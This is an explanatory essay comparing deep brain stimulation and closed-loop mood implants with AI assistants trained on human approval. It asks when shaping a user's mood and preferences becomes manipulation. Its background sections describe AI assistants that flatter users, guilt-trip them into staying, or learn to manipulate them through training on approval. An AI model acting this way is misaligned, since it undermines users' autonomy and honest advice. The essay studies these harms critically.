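# When AI systems that optimize a user's mental states cross from assistance into manipulation

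## Background: brain stimulation, AI assistants and manipulation

An AI assistant is a program that converses in ordinary language and carries out tasks for its users. Companies train these programs partly on human approval, and this training can lead a program to change how its users feel and what they want, including what they want from the program. Some of this influence is plainly help and some would count as manipulation on almost any definition, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about where the line runs. A related difficulty arises with deep brain stimulation (DBS), a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a chosen region of the brain. DBS can lift a patient's mood or alter their motives, and the patient then has to judge the treatment with a mind it has changed.

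### Deep brain stimulation

A surgeon places one or more electrodes deep in the brain and connects them, by a wire under the skin, to a pacemaker-like pulse generator near the collarbone. For movement disorders, the pulses are typically 2 to 4 volts, last 60 to 450 millionths of a second and repeat 130 to 185 times a second. Clinicians look for the right settings after the operation, and until recently they did so mostly by trial and error.

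*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for which regulators have approved DBS: Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, dystonia (a disorder of muscle tone and posture), epilepsy that drugs do not control, and obsessive–compulsive disorder that other treatments have not relieved. Depression is not on the list. Early studies reported antidepressant effects, but they were open-label (everyone involved knew who was receiving stimulation), and the review calls for placebo-controlled trials. Much of the evidence about DBS and mood therefore comes either from experimental treatment or from people who received an implant for another condition, often Parkinson's.

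Most implants are open-loop devices, which stimulate at fixed settings whatever state the patient is in. A closed-loop device measures brain activity and adjusts the stimulation in response, much as a thermostat adjusts a radiator. In Parkinson's disease, the signal it measures is usually the strength of the beta band (13 to 30 cycles a second), which correlates with the patient's difficulty in moving. In February 2025, the manufacturer Medtronic announced US approval of what it called the world's first adaptive (closed-loop) system for Parkinson's (Medtronic, 2025).

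Closed-loop devices for mood are at a much earlier stage. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports on one for treatment-resistant depression, tested in only six patients, with no control group and no published paper. Such a device also needs a target, the mental state or score it is set to bring about. The target is fairly obvious for a tremor, but for mood somebody has to decide which brain signal represents feeling well and how well the patient needs to feel.

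### AI assistants and training on approval

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou observe in *The Intercepted Self* (2025) that a program can only act as someone expects if it has a good deal of their context, such as messages, calendar, location and recent conversations, and that a program acting within a person's context also helps to shape it.

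Developers build an assistant in stages. They first train a large language model on a great quantity of text to predict the next word. That produces fluent writing but not yet a helpful partner in conversation, so in a later stage human raters look at two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the scores fit the choices through the equation

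$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an answer that leads by 2 points wins about 88% of the time. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that score as high as possible. The score is the assistant's reward, the general term for the number a learning system is trained to maximise.

The equation refers only to what raters picked, not to whether an answer is true or good for the person asking. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) note in *Playing with the dials of belief* that raters often reward agreeable answers even when these are not strictly correct. They connect this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Developers now also train models using feedback from other AI systems and written principles of conduct,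 which can counteract this tendency.

Training of this kind gives every user the same model. The model is mostly adapted to individual users afterwards, through the text it receives with each new message. This text can include the conversation so far, notes saved from earlier sessions, and preferences the user has stated or the system has inferred. According to Morrin and colleagues, an assistant with little memory feels like a series of isolated replies, while one with a long memory can bring back earlier disclosures and themes, so it seems more reliable and more like a person. They also expect personalised replies to drift toward the user's own phrasing and to favour arguments that suit the user's outlook. These are hypotheses about the effect on beliefs, but memory and personalisation are already ordinary features of current products.

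An assistant has no electrodes, so it has to rely on the user's words instead of a brain signal, though this may change. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) discusses using brain recordings from the scalp, instead of explicit ratings, as feedback for training language models. It also uses the terms open-loop and closed-loop, in a slightly different sense from the one common in DBS. It calls a chatbot's adaptation closed-loop when the response influences the mental state that prompted it.

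### Mood, preference and value

A mood is how a person feels over hours or days, largely regardless of what they are paying attention to. A preference is what they want, or want more than something else. A value is what they believe is worth wanting, and people use their values to criticise their own preferences.

A person's mood, preferences and values can change separately. Suppose a woman who is close to her family is in a very low mood and wants to miss her sister's wedding. If her mood lifts and she decides to go, her preference has changed but her values have not, and she is better off by her own standards. If instead she becomes cheerful but still stays away, and no longer thinks that family matters much, her evaluative standpoint has changed (the values and judgement by which a person decides whether a change in themselves is good). Asking her whether she is content would not distinguish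 the two cases, because she might say yes in both.

Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, draw a similar distinction between ways DBS might work. Stimulation could act on a patient's desires by weakening her wish to be thin, on her control over those desires by helping her resist that wish, or on her emotions by easing the fear that surrounds eating. She would eat and gain weight in each case, but Maslen and colleagues argue that the route matters for her autonomy. Someone who hates her compulsion and gains the power to resist it is in a different position from someone whose wishes a device has replaced.

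Autonomy here means governing one's choices by one's own values and judgement. It requires more than agency, which is the capacity to act on one's intentions. Agency also differs from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of having that capacity. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with Parkinson's who has more agency because she moves better with an implant, but a weaker sense of agency because she feels alienated from the device.

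People also care how their preferences come about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls these attitudes "preference-change preferences". For example, a man who is glad that he now enjoys running may still object when he learns that an app changed his preference by a method it hid from him.

### Assistance, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

One case can show how four kinds of influence differ. A user tells her assistant that she wants to stop chatting at eleven so she can get more sleep.

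- **Assistance** helps a person pursue aims that they have or would endorse. The assistant reminds her at eleven and ends the conversation.
- **Persuasion** tries to change what a person thinks or wants by giving reasons that they can weigh. She wavers, and the assistant sets out what short nights do to her concentration.
- **Manipulation** is influence that wrongs a person by undermining their control over what they think, feel or choose. Each time she says goodnight, the assistant answers with a line that makes her feel guilty for leaving, and she stays.
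- **Coercion** gets its way by threats or by removing acceptable alternatives. The service will delete her saved conversations unless she keeps up a daily minimum.

These are working definitions, and the third leaves open what counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that there is no consensus definition and that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It also warns that a system may learn to manipulate without its designers intending it to. The guilt-inducing goodnight could arise this way, without anyone writing it, if replies like it kept people talking and training reinforced them.

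*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adopts the view of Susser and colleagues that manipulation undermines autonomy, while rational persuasion preserves it, and that people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats covertness as a common but not necessary feature of manipulation. Changing someone's mood or preferences, as friends, teachers and good doctors constantly do, is not enough to count as manipulation on any of these views.

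The line between manipulation and coercion is not sharp either. Maslen and colleagues discuss limited circumstances in which merely offering DBS could put some coercive pressure on a patient, even though an offer seems only to add an option.

### The analogy

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) can affect a patient's mood and motives, and so change how the patient judges the treatment. The patient's satisfaction afterwards is therefore weaker evidence of success than it would be after a hip replacement. An AI assistant that adapts to a user's approval can also affect that user's mood and motives, which makes the user's satisfaction weaker evidence for the same reason. Clinicians have treated patients in this position for two decades, and people who build or test assistants can learn from the resulting case reports, consent practices and measurements.

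Users who are content with an AI assistant are not necessarily victims of manipulation, just as a patient who recovers from depression and is grateful for her brain implant is not necessarily deceiving herself. She held her earlier view while depressed, so it is not automatically the right one.

Tesink and colleagues describe a hypothetical Patient X, who agrees to a closed-loop implant that will regulate her mood. Her doctors tell her that its algorithm will adapt over time, and they plan for it to act on the serotonin system, as her earlier medication did. Months later the device detects the start of a depressive episode and, having learned a new pattern, stimulates the brain's dopamine reward circuits instead. This prevents the episode but leaves her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. She arguably never agreed to this method, since agreeing to a system that adapts does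 not mean agreeing to everything it may learn to do. Tesink and colleagues compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst and performs a second procedure during the same operation. They also argue that the device itself might infringe her rights, which requires treating it as a minimal sort of moral agent. Many philosophers would reject that step, but the point about consent seems to hold without it.

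The feedback loop is looser with AI assistants, because the raters who compare answers during training are usually not the people who will use the assistant for a year. The system is therefore not simply trained on the approval of people it has already influenced. The loop closes when a company feeds users' own ratings back into training, when the assistant's memory tailors replies to what a user has welcomed before, or when the company keeps whichever version people return to. Some evidence suggests that influence and approval go together. Morrin and colleagues describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while participants tended to see the chatbot as unbiased and to want more of it.

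The medical evidence is also weaker than the analogy might suggest. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 publications from 2014 to 2024, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, 10 were interview studies and only 2 reported quantitative data. Some authors argue that ethicists have exaggerated how often DBS changes a patient's personality. The review is more useful on practice, reporting that many patients remembered key consent information poorly after the operation and that relatives often saw the changes differently from the patient. Several authors therefore want consent to be a continuing conversation that includes repeated reassessment and involves family or caregivers.

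Few publications directly compare AI with brain stimulation, and none seems to do so in detail for DBS. Saracini (2026) comes closest in *Cognitive sovereignty and neuro-justice*. She calls personalised AI an "indirect neurotechnology" that mirrors some effects of direct brain stimulation, but her subject is global justice and she does not develop the comparison. Singh (2026), in *AI as Neurotechnology*, a presentation to the German Ethics Council, also groups AI with DBS and pills as something that acts on the brain.

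The most developed comparison is with drugs. Morrin and colleagues propose a "virtual psychopharmacology" in which an assistant's settings resemble doses. In their account, warmth, memory and affirmation raise the weight a user gives to the assistant's statements, somewhat as heightened dopamine makes certain cues feel significant, while calibrated disagreement loosens fixed beliefs. They claim only that the direction of the effect is similar, not that the same thing happens in the brain. The main reason to prefer deep brain stimulation (DBS) as the model is that an adaptive implant and an assistant with a memory both respond to the person using them, whereas a drug does not.

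DBS and AI assistants differ greatly. DBS requires surgery, so patients know that something is acting on their brain, whereas someone who opens an assistant to fix a spreadsheet may not expect it to affect their mental state. DBS also starts from a diagnosis, which gives the clinician a symptom to measure and a reason to alter the patient's state. An assistant works through conversation, which, unlike an electrical pulse, can include reasons that the user may examine and reject.

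*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026) describes flattery as one of the engaging properties that big technology companies design into chatbots, and reports that users prefer and trust it. The closest parallel in the DBS literature is "brainjacking", the unauthorised control of someone's implant. In *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues fear that it could let third parties influence a patient's emotions and motives. A company can tune its own assistant without any unauthorised access. As for scale, Kusterbeck, in an article on the ethics of DBS, gives an estimate of 263,000 implanted devices, while *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) puts ChatGPT's traffic alone at 18 billion messages a week by July 2025.

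Clinicians have the further advantage that they can turn a stimulator down and ask the patient again. Shaw and colleagues note that the field generally regards DBS as reversible for this sort of reason. A user can stop talking to an assistant, but she may retain what she learned from the conversations. Morrin and colleagues report that when people developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, a short break may weaken the belief in some cases, but in others it persists.

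## What deep brain stimulation changes in mood, character and sense of self

DBS effectively relieves the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Some of the first signs that it might also disturb a patient's sense of self came from interviews with people whose movement had improved. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) traces much of the later debate to a few studies from the 2000s, including two that Yves Agid, Michael Schüpbach and their colleagues published in 2006. In *The doctor is happy, the patient less so?*, Agid and colleagues reported that some patients no longer recognised themselves. One of Schüpbach's patients said, "I do not feel like myself anymore." Ethicists now call this experience self-estrangement.

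*Subthalamic Stimulation Improves Short-Term Satisfaction with Life and Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* reports that Schüpbach and colleagues found patients had more difficulties with their spouses, families and working life after surgery. One explanation they discussed was that successful surgery changes a person's life suddenly and profoundly.

These interviews established that self-estrangement happens, but not how often. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the early research recruited whoever was easy to reach and asked patients to look back after the operation.

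### What patients report

The question is harder with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD), because these patients undergo DBS to think and feel differently. *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) reports the first interview study of such patients. Of the 18 interviewed about whether they had changed as a person, 13 felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. The researchers chose the 18 for variety, so the proportions may not hold for OCD patients in general. The hospital also combined DBS with cognitive behavioural therapy, which may account for some of the change.

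The participants' accounts are more informative than the count. One woman wanted sex all the time, but felt as if the desire belonged to someone standing next to her. The feeling went away after her therapist changed the settings. Another participant, called Janet in the study, lost many of her symptoms but also lost friends, because she now spoke her mind. She could no longer concentrate on a book, and she disliked being less interested in other people. Still, she thought that this was who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. A patient can therefore dislike a change and still regard it as her own, and de Haan and colleagues note that a welcome change may feel alien.

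Participants had several ways of deciding which changes were their own. Nine compared themselves with how they had been before the illness, which is difficult for someone who fell ill as a child. One man noticed his father's habits in his own new behaviour and took that as a good sign. Another participant judged by whether the change felt good.

de Haan and colleagues conclude that DBS mostly altered how participants behaved towards others and left their convictions alone. If that is right, the evaluative standpoint from which they judged these changes survived the treatment. Janet may be an exception. Before the operation she cared more about keeping a friendship than about her own feelings, and afterwards she did not, which looks more like a change in her values than like new courage in acting on old ones.

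Self-estrangement can also be welcome. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed people with Parkinson's and distinguished two forms of self-estrangement, both involving a change in character that the patient did not choose. In deteriorative estrangement, patients feel that they have changed for the worse and are powerless over it. In restorative estrangement, they feel that the change has brought back something central to them from before the disease. Pugh reports that the form patients experienced seemed to be associated with how they had seen themselves in relation to their illness before surgery.

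Patients interviewed only after surgery have to rely on memory to compare themselves with how they were before. To avoid this, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023) interviewed six patients and five caregivers before the operation, and all but one patient again nine to eleven months after stimulation began, for *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*. Before surgery, most of them worried less about personality than about whether the treatment would work. One man wondered whether he would come out "like Jekyll and Hyde", with different values. Afterwards he said he was the man he had been 20 years earlier. His caregiver largely agreed, but found him a little more self-centred, which she attributed to his long illness.

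Two patients whose mood improved for months felt that their old self had returned. Three whose improvement was slight, or lasted only two or three days at a time, caught glimpses of it. Those who did not benefit felt fundamentally unchanged. The interviews also revealed new irritability or anger in three cases, and one patient had manic episodes during which she did not feel like herself. In this tiny sample, the sense of self seems to have followed mood fairly closely, which makes it hard to say what an antidepressant treatment with no effect on the self would look like. De Haan and colleagues raise the same doubt about OCD, since the only participant who noticed no change was the one who had benefited least.

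### When mood rises too far

Stimulation can also raise mood above normal into hypomania, a milder form of mania that can make a person euphoric or irritable, talk fast, sleep little and act on impulse. For *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease*, researchers at a San Francisco centre reviewed the records of 82 Parkinson's patients with DBS and found nine (11%) in whom stimulation had caused abnormally elevated mood. The rate among all patients could well be lower, because the review covered only patients seen by the centre's psychiatrist, and doctors tend to refer severe cases. Earlier reports found hypomania or mania in 4% to 15% of patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's.

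One of the nine, a 73-year-old man, was calm and said little until a clinician raised the voltage from 2.7 to 3.5 volts. About 15 minutes later he was restless and very talkative. The clinician lowered the voltage and the symptoms stopped. Two weeks later the clinic tried the higher setting again, and he became euphoric and waved his arms as if conducting an orchestra. Another man spent 10 to 12 hours a day reading about Parkinson's, convinced he would solve the disease.

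Cases like these are the best evidence that the current itself can change a person's mood. The article describes five patients in detail, and in four of them the elevated mood returned when clinicians used the same electrode contacts again. Neither coincidence nor the slow progress of the disease would produce that pattern. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, likewise report that hypomania is often transient and that clinicians can usually manage it by adjusting the settings. The adjustment may weaken control of movement, though, because in several of the San Francisco cases the contacts that raised the patient's mood also best controlled his movement.

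### Where patients and others disagree

Someone in an elevated mood may not notice it. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (*Acta Neurochirurgica*, 2006) describes two Parkinson's patients with no history of mood disorder who moved dramatically better after DBS and complained of no side effects. Their families reported harmful hypomanic behaviour, which the doctors would have missed if they had relied on the patients' own accounts. The doctors readjusted the stimulation, which ended the hypomania and kept the improvement in movement.

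The same thing can happen with milder changes. De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues of 40 Parkinson's patients, three months after surgery. Relatives found the patients less thoughtful and more likely to act on impulse, but the patients did not report this. Pham and colleagues suggest that DBS may make people less able to notice changes in their own behaviour.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 DBS patients and their close relatives to judge in retrospect how the patient had changed. The two groups' answers differed significantly only on agreeableness, which covers helpfulness and trust. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while several relatives thought the patient had become less so (seven according to the results section, four according to the abstract).

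Relatives can be biased too. They may never have known the patient without the illness, and the change may have upset their own lives. One of de Haan's participants, called Adrian in the study, developed OCD at 13 and lost about 95% of his compulsions after DBS. He is delighted, enjoys parties and dinners, and believes he is now the man he would have been without the disorder. His wife, who had only known him with OCD before the treatment, is glad that he suffers less, but she told the interviewer, "This is not the man I married." He talks to strangers in shops and does not notice when people find him annoying. They agree that he has changed enormously but disagree about whether the new Adrian is the real one.

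Standard questionnaires have so far done little to settle such disagreements. Lewis and colleagues gave 27 Parkinson's patients several personality scales and also interviewed them, but Pugh reports that important changes described in the interviews did not appear in the scores. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed this research and found very little evidence that DBS alters broad traits such as extraversion. They found somewhat more consistent gains in what patients could do at work, at leisure and with other people. The few interview studies on self-image had mixed results. Most samples were too small to detect anything but large effects, so the flat trait scores are weak evidence that nothing changed.

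The study by Merner and colleagues handles this problem better than most. Before surgery, each Parkinson's patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, most commonly traits such as cheerfulness, humour and sociability. The patient and a care partner then rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery and 6 and 12 months after it. Forty-nine pairs completed the study, and the average ratings went up. By the patients' own ratings, 23 patients rose by at least one standard deviation on some characteristic and 4 fell by that much. By the care partners' ratings, 21 rose and 4 fell.

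This is probably the best evidence that most Parkinson's patients keep what they value in themselves. But these ratings could miss a new and unwelcome trait of the kind that relatives in Pham's study described, because a man who fears losing his sense of humour will not think to list recklessness. The study also had no comparison group of patients without DBS.

### How common the changes are, and what causes them

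Gilbert, who had described the two kinds of estrangement, later wrote a paper with John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen arguing that ethicists had inflated a "bubble" around DBS and personality. They said the debate rested on limited evidence and on speculation about how widespread the changes are and whether stimulation causes them. They still regard the changes as a serious ethical concern. They seem to be right that the evidence is thin, since Shaw and colleagues found so few publications with quantitative data. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?* takes the worry about identity seriously but also accepts that many patients show no noticeable change.

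Robyn Bluhm and Laura Cabrera's reply, *It's not just counting that counts*, argues that even if a change is rare, people still need to know what it is like and why it matters to the person who undergoes it. In a later work, which Pugh discusses, Bluhm and colleagues argue that ethicists have wrongly treated mania as an extreme version of what ordinary DBS patients go through, when the two raise different kinds of concern. If they are right, the 11% from San Francisco is weak evidence of how many patients will struggle to get used to themselves, and the reassuring averages from Merner and colleagues are weak evidence about the risk of mania.

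It is harder to tell whether stimulation causes these changes, because so much else changes at the same time. Wilt and colleagues give estimates that 30% to 40% of people with Parkinson's have depression or anxiety, and that 17% to 70% are apathetic, whether or not they have an implant. Dopamine drugs for the disease can cause gambling or hypersexuality. Doctors often reduce these drugs after a successful operation, which may lead to apathy. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises an Australian study that interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after it. The study found personality changes, but they were most pronounced where they accompanied the progression of the disease.

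Getting well can also be a shock, which Gilbert calls the "burden of normality". A person who has organised decades around an illness has to work out how to live without it, and so does the family. One husband in the study by Thomson and colleagues had made all the decisions for ten years and expected to find it hard to stop. After his wife's mood improved, he said their relationship was better but more complicated. Any effective treatment might have had the same effect on them.

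Scharfenort and colleagues offer a rough check, because they also questioned 15 patients who received a Parkinson's drug through an intestinal pump and had no electrodes. In both groups, about two-thirds of patients thought they had become less conscientious and more than half thought they had become more neurotic (anxious and emotionally unstable), so these perceived changes can occur without electrodes. The groups differed on extraversion, which 12 of the 17 DBS patients thought had declined, while pump patients tended to report an increase. But this contrast is hard to interpret, because the DBS patients had typically been treated for four years and the pump patients for six months.

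Clinicians can produce and remove some sudden changes of mood by changing a stimulation setting, so stimulation clearly causes them. The causes of slower changes in character are still hard to separate, and several may contribute in any one patient.

### Becoming a different person

Patients sometimes say that DBS has made them a different person. Philosophers distinguish two things this could mean, one of which concerns numerical identity, or being one and the same person over time. On one view, a person is a human animal and remains the same person for as long as that animal lives, so DBS could not change a living patient's numerical identity. Derek Parfit's psychological view requires overlapping chains of direct connections, such as remembering an event, acting on an earlier intention or continuing to hold a belief. Over any day, a person needs at least half as many of these connections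 as nearly every actual person has. Severe Alzheimer's disease might break such a chain, but Pugh finds little evidence that DBS typically comes close to this. If DBS did break the chain, the person who consented to the operation would no longer exist to benefit from it.

Narrative identity concerns which values, desires and other features make someone the person she is. Marya Schechtman holds that people constitute themselves by understanding their lives as a story. The story may contain great changes, but it has to meet two constraints. The articulation constraint requires the person to be able to explain why she acted as she did and how the parts of her life fit together. The reality constraint requires the story to fit basic facts about the world. Schechtman thinks DBS can make both harder to meet. If the stimulation directly produced a new desire, the patient may be unable to explain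 it by anything she thought or experienced, and if she presents it as natural growth, she gets the facts wrong.

Françoise Baylis replies that the patient does have an explanation, because she consented to the treatment. She also argues that if DBS threatens identity merely by interrupting a life story, so does every serious illness, and the claim becomes trivial. She makes an exception for cases such as pathological gambling, where stimulation may leave a person unable to contribute meaningfully to the authorship of her own life. Baylis and Schechtman disagree less than it appears from this exchange, since Schechtman herself recommends that patients make sense of sudden changes by recalling that they chose the treatment.

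A patient's consent to DBS explains why something about her changed, but often not why she changed in that particular way. *Losing Meaning* (Leuenberger, 2021) compares DBS with reading a book. If a book changes someone's values, its content helps to explain why she ended up with these new values and not others, whereas an electrical pulse has no such content. Leuenberger quotes a patient who, after DBS, stopped on her way somewhere and bought a backless dress quite unlike anything she usually wore, a choice that her consent to brain surgery does little to explain.

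Even a change that the patient badly wants can be unsettling for this reason. Helmut Dubiel, a German sociologist with Parkinson's, had been depressed for a year as a side effect of DBS when an adjustment to the device lifted the depression within a second, "as if an iron band around my soul had snapped". He was so happy that friends thought he had fallen in love. But he also found it humiliating that the depression lifted so easily, because during that year his sorrows had seemed to be about something. Leuenberger thinks that a patient can recover some meaning by connecting the change to her decision to have treatment, especially if she sought and expected that change. Baylis's reply therefore works well for someone who has DBS to relieve depression and gets that relief, but less well for someone who has it for a tremor and starts to gamble.

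De Haan and colleagues object that Schechtman's constraints are too easy to meet. "This is a side effect" and "this is who I really am" may both fit the known facts, and the constraints can't be used to choose between them. A patient could also revise her story about herself when her doctor should have adjusted the stimulator's settings.

Another approach is to consider what has changed instead of how. Karsten Witt and colleagues give most weight to core attitudes, those on which many of a person's other attitudes depend. This comes closer to the evaluative standpoint, though de Haan and colleagues point out that even a core attitude can change authentically, as when someone loses her faith in God. Pugh similarly points out that no theory of authenticity implies that a change of personality is inauthentic just because it is a change. If people have a fixed true self, illness may have been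 hiding it, and if they instead create themselves, a patient may make the new traits her own.

So a change of character after DBS does not by itself show that the treatment has harmed the patient or reduced her autonomy, and a patient can be content when something is wrong, as the two hypomanic patients were. De Haan and colleagues suggest that clinicians don't need a full theory of the self if they ask whether the patient feels that the changes fit her, and whether she and the people close to her disagree about them. Clinicians can use the answers to decide when to try another setting. Adrian's clinicians tried this, but his compulsions returned immediately, so the couple had to choose between the OCD and the strain on their marriage.

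## How closed-loop implants read and adjust mood

A closed-loop implant can deliver stimulation hundreds of times a day without a clinician's involvement. In one well-documented case, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) built and tested a mood implant for a 36-year-old woman who had had severe depression since childhood. Neither combinations of antidepressants nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped her. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the work.

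### One patient's loop

The team needed to find a brain signal that tracked her depression and a place where stimulation relieved it. Surgeons temporarily implanted ten electrodes across five brain regions, and the researchers recorded from them for ten days while she completed 335 mood ratings. The trial admitted only people whose mood varied, and the researchers encouraged variation by having her recall events from her life, watch films and use social media. An algorithm then sorted her depression and anxiety ratings into high-severity and low-severity states.

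About five times a day she also rested for 15 minutes and then rated her symptoms. The researchers trained a statistical model to identify which state she was in from these recordings. Using only gamma activity (fast rhythms above roughly 30 cycles a second) in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, the model correctly classified 77% of recordings not used in training.

Stimulation worked best in the right ventral capsule/ventral striatum, an area involved in the brain's reward pathway, where it eased the patient's symptoms in 11 of 13 trials. The surgeons removed the ten electrodes and later implanted a permanent device designed for epilepsy, with one lead to sense activity in the amygdala and another to stimulate the reward area.

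The researchers tuned the detector for the next two and a half months before letting it trigger any treatment. They settled on a threshold of 0.8% of the device's full amplitude scale, checked over a sliding two-second window. In 18 ten-minute recordings, the number of times gamma crossed this threshold predicted her state with 87% accuracy.

The researchers also had to choose a dose. Six-second bursts at 1 milliamp helped the patient, and she could not feel them. At 2 milliamps, or with other contacts, she noticed the current and in some trials responded less well. The researchers preferred bursts she could not feel, to avoid interrupting her normal activities. Whether unfelt influence can be manipulative is a separate question, but she had at least consented to a study of this kind of stimulation.

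The patient's gamma activity crossed the threshold 468 times on an average day. Stimulation late in the evening disturbed her sleep, so the team capped the device at 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes of stimulation in total. The count reset at seven each morning.

They turned on closed-loop stimulation on day 74. By the next morning, her score on a six-item depression scale had dropped from 12 to 1. Her score on a longer scale, the MADRS, fell from 33 to 14 in twelve days, and several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission.

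Surgery alone does not explain this, because she still scored 33 after more than two months with the implant. Expectation might explain some of it. The clinicians sometimes knew which stimulation she was getting, and the study had no long period of sham treatment for comparison. The before-and-after comparison also uses only two or three ratings from the week before the switch. Scangos and colleagues present the case as a proof of concept and leave the question of efficacy to controlled trials.

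### What people fixed and what ran alone

The researchers chose the marker, the threshold, the stimulation site, the dose and the cap. They also set the target, the patient's low-severity state, which they defined from her own ratings. The device automatically detected when the marker crossed the threshold and delivered bursts of stimulation, but it did not learn and could not change any of these settings.

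Even the automatic part of the system did less than the term "closed-loop" suggests. The patient reached the daily cap on stimulation on 81% of days, at about 7:40 p.m. on average. On those days she received the same total dose, and her brain activity affected only the timing. A simple timer might have worked nearly as well, and a single case without a comparison cannot rule that out.

The fixed limits on the UCSF device have the advantage that they involve no waiting. An electrode cannot stimulate a circuit it does not reach, and the device could not exceed the dose that the researchers had programmed. Patient X, by comparison, is a hypothetical woman whose implant learned to stimulate her reward circuits and left her euphoric. Tesink and colleagues consider making such a device consult a doctor before it does certain things, but object that waiting for approval could be harmful when an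 episode is starting. The UCSF device also acted on reward circuits, so that alone can't be the objection to Patient X's treatment. The difference is that people had tested the site on the UCSF patient and chosen it before the device ran alone.

Future devices will probably leave more to software. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian optimisation, which tries one setting, records the result and uses it to choose the next. This requires a measure of success, and no standard one exists. Some researchers therefore ask patients to compare each setting with the last, much as an optician does with lenses. Developers train AI assistants in a similar way, on people's choices between answers, and the two methods have a similar weakness. A patient may prefer the setting that feels best to the one that serves her best. The UCSF patient preferred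 the contacts that the team went on to use, and found their effect pleasurable and energising. Her symptom scores also supported that choice, but a patient's preferences and symptom scores may not always agree.

### If the marker drifts

The device responds to gamma activity in the amygdala, which is only a proxy for depression. The relation between the two could change over the years. Lampert and colleagues report that signals from implanted brain–computer interfaces change as scar tissue forms, recordings degrade and users adapt. Scangos and colleagues leave such drift to future work.

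The consequences depend on how the marker drifts. If gamma rises for reasons unrelated to mood, the device will stimulate the patient when she is well. The cap would limit this to half an hour a day, but she would use up her allowance earlier and have none left if she feels depressed later that day. If gamma falls while the depression stays, the device will stop treating her, and its log will look the same as if she had recovered.

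Treatment could also break the link by lowering gamma without relieving the depression. The team had some evidence against this from the mapping stage, but from only five trials. Gamma fell in both trials that reduced her symptoms and in none of the three that did not.

Even without drift, the marker responds to more than depression. Gamma also rose with her anxiety, and the device has no information about whether she has a good reason to be anxious. A week of waiting for a biopsy result might set off the same bursts as a relapse.

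The obvious safeguard is to keep asking the patient how she feels. She rated her mood at home two or three times a day, and over two months the daily number of detections followed her ratings much better than chance would predict. If the two stopped matching, her clinicians could retune the detector. But this check works only if her ratings remain trustworthy. The six-item scale covers sadness, guilt, apathy, fatigue, anxiety and energy, so a person who had become far too cheerful could score close to zero. Hypomania like that of the two Parkinson's patients whose families raised the alarm could therefore look like an excellent result. That is a reason to ask someone who knows the patient as well.

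### How strong the evidence is

Most research on DBS for depression has used open-loop devices, and the two largest randomised trials found no benefit over sham stimulation. Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarise both in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. One trial stimulated the ventral capsule/ventral striatum, and 20% of patients responded to real stimulation against 14% to sham. According to NEJM Clinician, this trial enrolled only 30 of a planned 208 patients and had a four-month blinded phase, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The other trial had 90 patients and stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, another region involved in mood. In that trial, 20% responded to real stimulation and 17% to sham, and it stopped halfway because an interim analysis suggested continuing would be futile.

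Researchers disagree about why these trials failed. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression* suggests that blinded phases of six months or less may be too short for a treatment that takes weeks or months to work, and that some electrodes may have missed the best position. The UCSF team suspects that depression involves different circuits in different people, so no single site suits everyone. Their patient's overnight improvement fits the second explanation better, but the trials may also have failed because the treatment does little for most patients.

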